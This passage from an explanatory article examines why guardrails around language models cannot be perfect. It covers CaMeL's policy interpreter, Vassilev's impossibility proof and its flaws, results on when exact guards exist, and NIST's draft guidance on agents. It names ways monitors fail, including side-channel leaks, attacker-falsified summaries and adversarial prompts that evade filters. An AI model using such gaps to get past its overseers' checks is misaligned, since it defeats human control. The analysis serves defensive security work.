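The guarantee depends on the interpreter having no bugs and on someone writing good policies. If a policy constantly interrupts users, they will learn to approve everything. Information can also leak through side channels. For example, if the number of web requests depends on a private value, an outsider who counts the requests learns something about that value. And if the user only wants a summary of the notes, an attacker can make the summary false without any tool call breaking a policy.

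### Vassilev's impossibility proof

Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, claims to have proved that no set of guardrails can be robust against every adversarial prompt. He uses "guardrails" to mean all the rules, filters and monitors around a model. The magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the proof in 2026, and NIST (2026) presents it as support for a "continuous-monitor-and-update" approach to security.

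The main theorem assumes that prompts can have any length, that computation is unlimited and that the policy forbids infinitely many prompts. The last assumption is mild, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with a harmless sentence. A "checker" represents the guardrails and accepts a statement only if the statement is true and has a proof that the checker can verify.

The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

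1. Pick a number $n$. Only finitely many programs are $n$ bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts $x$, it is true that every program that prints $x$ is longer than $n$ bits.
2. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some forbidden prompt.
3. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, and prints the first prompt for which the checker accepts the statement.
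4. This program needs to contain $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits, and a fixed amount of other code. If $n$ is a million and the other code takes 50,000 bits, the program has about 50,020 bits. It prints a prompt that supposedly no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

So for large $n$ the checker cannot verify the statement, although it is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

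The theorem doesn't show that a forbidden prompt gets past the guardrails. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, but a guardrail only has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, yet a simple word search blocks them all.

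Vassilev adds a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and Vassilev is right that no organisation could test them all to compile the list. But this practical obstacle doesn't make a perfect filter logically impossible.

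The finite version also has a problem when $n$ is large. A program can print any prompt by containing it, so once $n$ is somewhat larger than the longest prompt, the statement in step 1 is false for every prompt. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker can't verify a false statement, but in this case there is no true statement that the checker fails to verify.

His practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. He recommends searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the guardrails to cover them, since prompts that worked before an update may fail after it. This is the same reactive cycle as in spam filtering, except that the designer tries to find the attacks before attackers do.

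*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives another impossibility result, this one for wrappers that process a prompt before the model sees it. The result assumes that the wrapper is continuous and preserves the model's usefulness. To see how such assumptions can make a wrapper fail, suppose that prompts lie on a line and that those below 5 are safe. A useful wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged, so 4.9 stays 4.9 and 4.99 stays 4.99. A continuous wrapper gives close prompts close results, so it must also leave 5 unchanged and can't move it into the safe region. This argument doesn't apply to a filter that passes 4.99 and refuses 5, because such a filter is not continuous.

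### Policies that a guard can enforce exactly

Amer and colleagues prove a result closer to what Vassilev wanted. They study a guard that reads a model's outputs, and call it exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can correctly determine for every string whether the policy forbids it.

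If an algorithm can decide whether a string is forbidden, the designer can use it as the guard. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, we can decide whether a string is forbidden by searching for a prompt that can produce it and then running the guard. The search always ends because every string is a possible output, so this procedure decides the policy.

Many policies about meaning or effects are undecidable. For example, a policy might forbid programs that delete files when they run. If a delete command is added to the end of a program that deletes nothing, the new program deletes files exactly when the original finishes. A guard that applied this policy without error would therefore reveal whether any such program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

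The possibility of exact enforcement depends on what the policy forbids and where the designer enforces it:

| What the policy forbids | Where it is enforced | Exact enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Listed phrases | Text of the output | Possible |
| False statements of arithmetic | Text of the output | Impossible |
| Programs that would take a harmful action | Text of the program | Impossible |
| The harmful action itself | Running program, if a monitor sees and can stop every action | Possible |
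| Any fixed set of strings, with a limit on output length | Text of the output | Possible in principle |

The "impossible" entries assume that nothing restricts the outputs. If every program the model writes must finish within a number of steps that can be computed from its text, a guard can run it for that long and check its behavior. The last row covers real language models, which all have a maximum output length. Amer and colleagues prove that no single method can build the exact guard for every length limit when the underlying policy is undecidable. They point out that this doesn't make the guard for a particular system unavailable or computationally demanding.

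Even when a policy is undecidable, a guard can block every forbidden output by blocking everything. Any guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones, but those may be strings that hardly anyone would want. For any fixed distribution of outputs, some guard blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as the designer likes.

A low average error is little evidence that a guard will stop an attacker, because the attacker chooses his inputs. If attackers account for a share $\alpha$ of all uses, succeed with probability $\sigma$, and cause a loss of at least $\lambda$ with each success, the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$. With one attacker in 10,000 uses, a success rate of one half and a loss of $1 million per success, the expected loss is $50 per use, however well the guard does on everyone else.

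CaMeL's interpreter exercises the kind of control described in the fourth row of the table. The interpreter can enforce a rule such as "no payment to an account the user didn't name" because it intercepts every payment before it happens. But delivering a text can itself be a violation, as with an email that contains misleading advice. The monitor would then have to check the text before releasing it, which brings back the guard's problem. Amer and colleagues prove that no monitor is exact in that case if the policy on texts is undecidable.

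### NIST's guidance on agents

NIST published a draft of its new taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), on 9 November 2026. Vassilev wrote it with Alina Oprea, Alie Fordyce, Xander Davies and Maia Hamin, and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft refers to AI systems as "SI systems" because a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence". NIST's announcement focuses on attacks on agents and how to mitigate them, and the draft indexes these attacks separately.

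The draft describes methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks, which implies that some attacks may succeed. The previous edition, of March 2025, was explicit about limits. According to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, it warned that agents share the weaknesses of language models and add risks of their own, and that reliable benchmarks for mitigations were lacking. It also recommended judging a mitigation by how well it handles unforeseen attacks as well as known ones. Vassilev told the magazine that the edition discussed theoretical barriers so that readers would look for other ways to harden their infrastructure.

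NIST described some of those other ways in October 2026, in ten principles for managing the identity of agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* quotes NIST's position that "guardrails alone are insufficient". The principles give each agent its own identity and keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable. They also call for a record of the agent's actions that it can't alter. Like CaMeL's policies, they separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.
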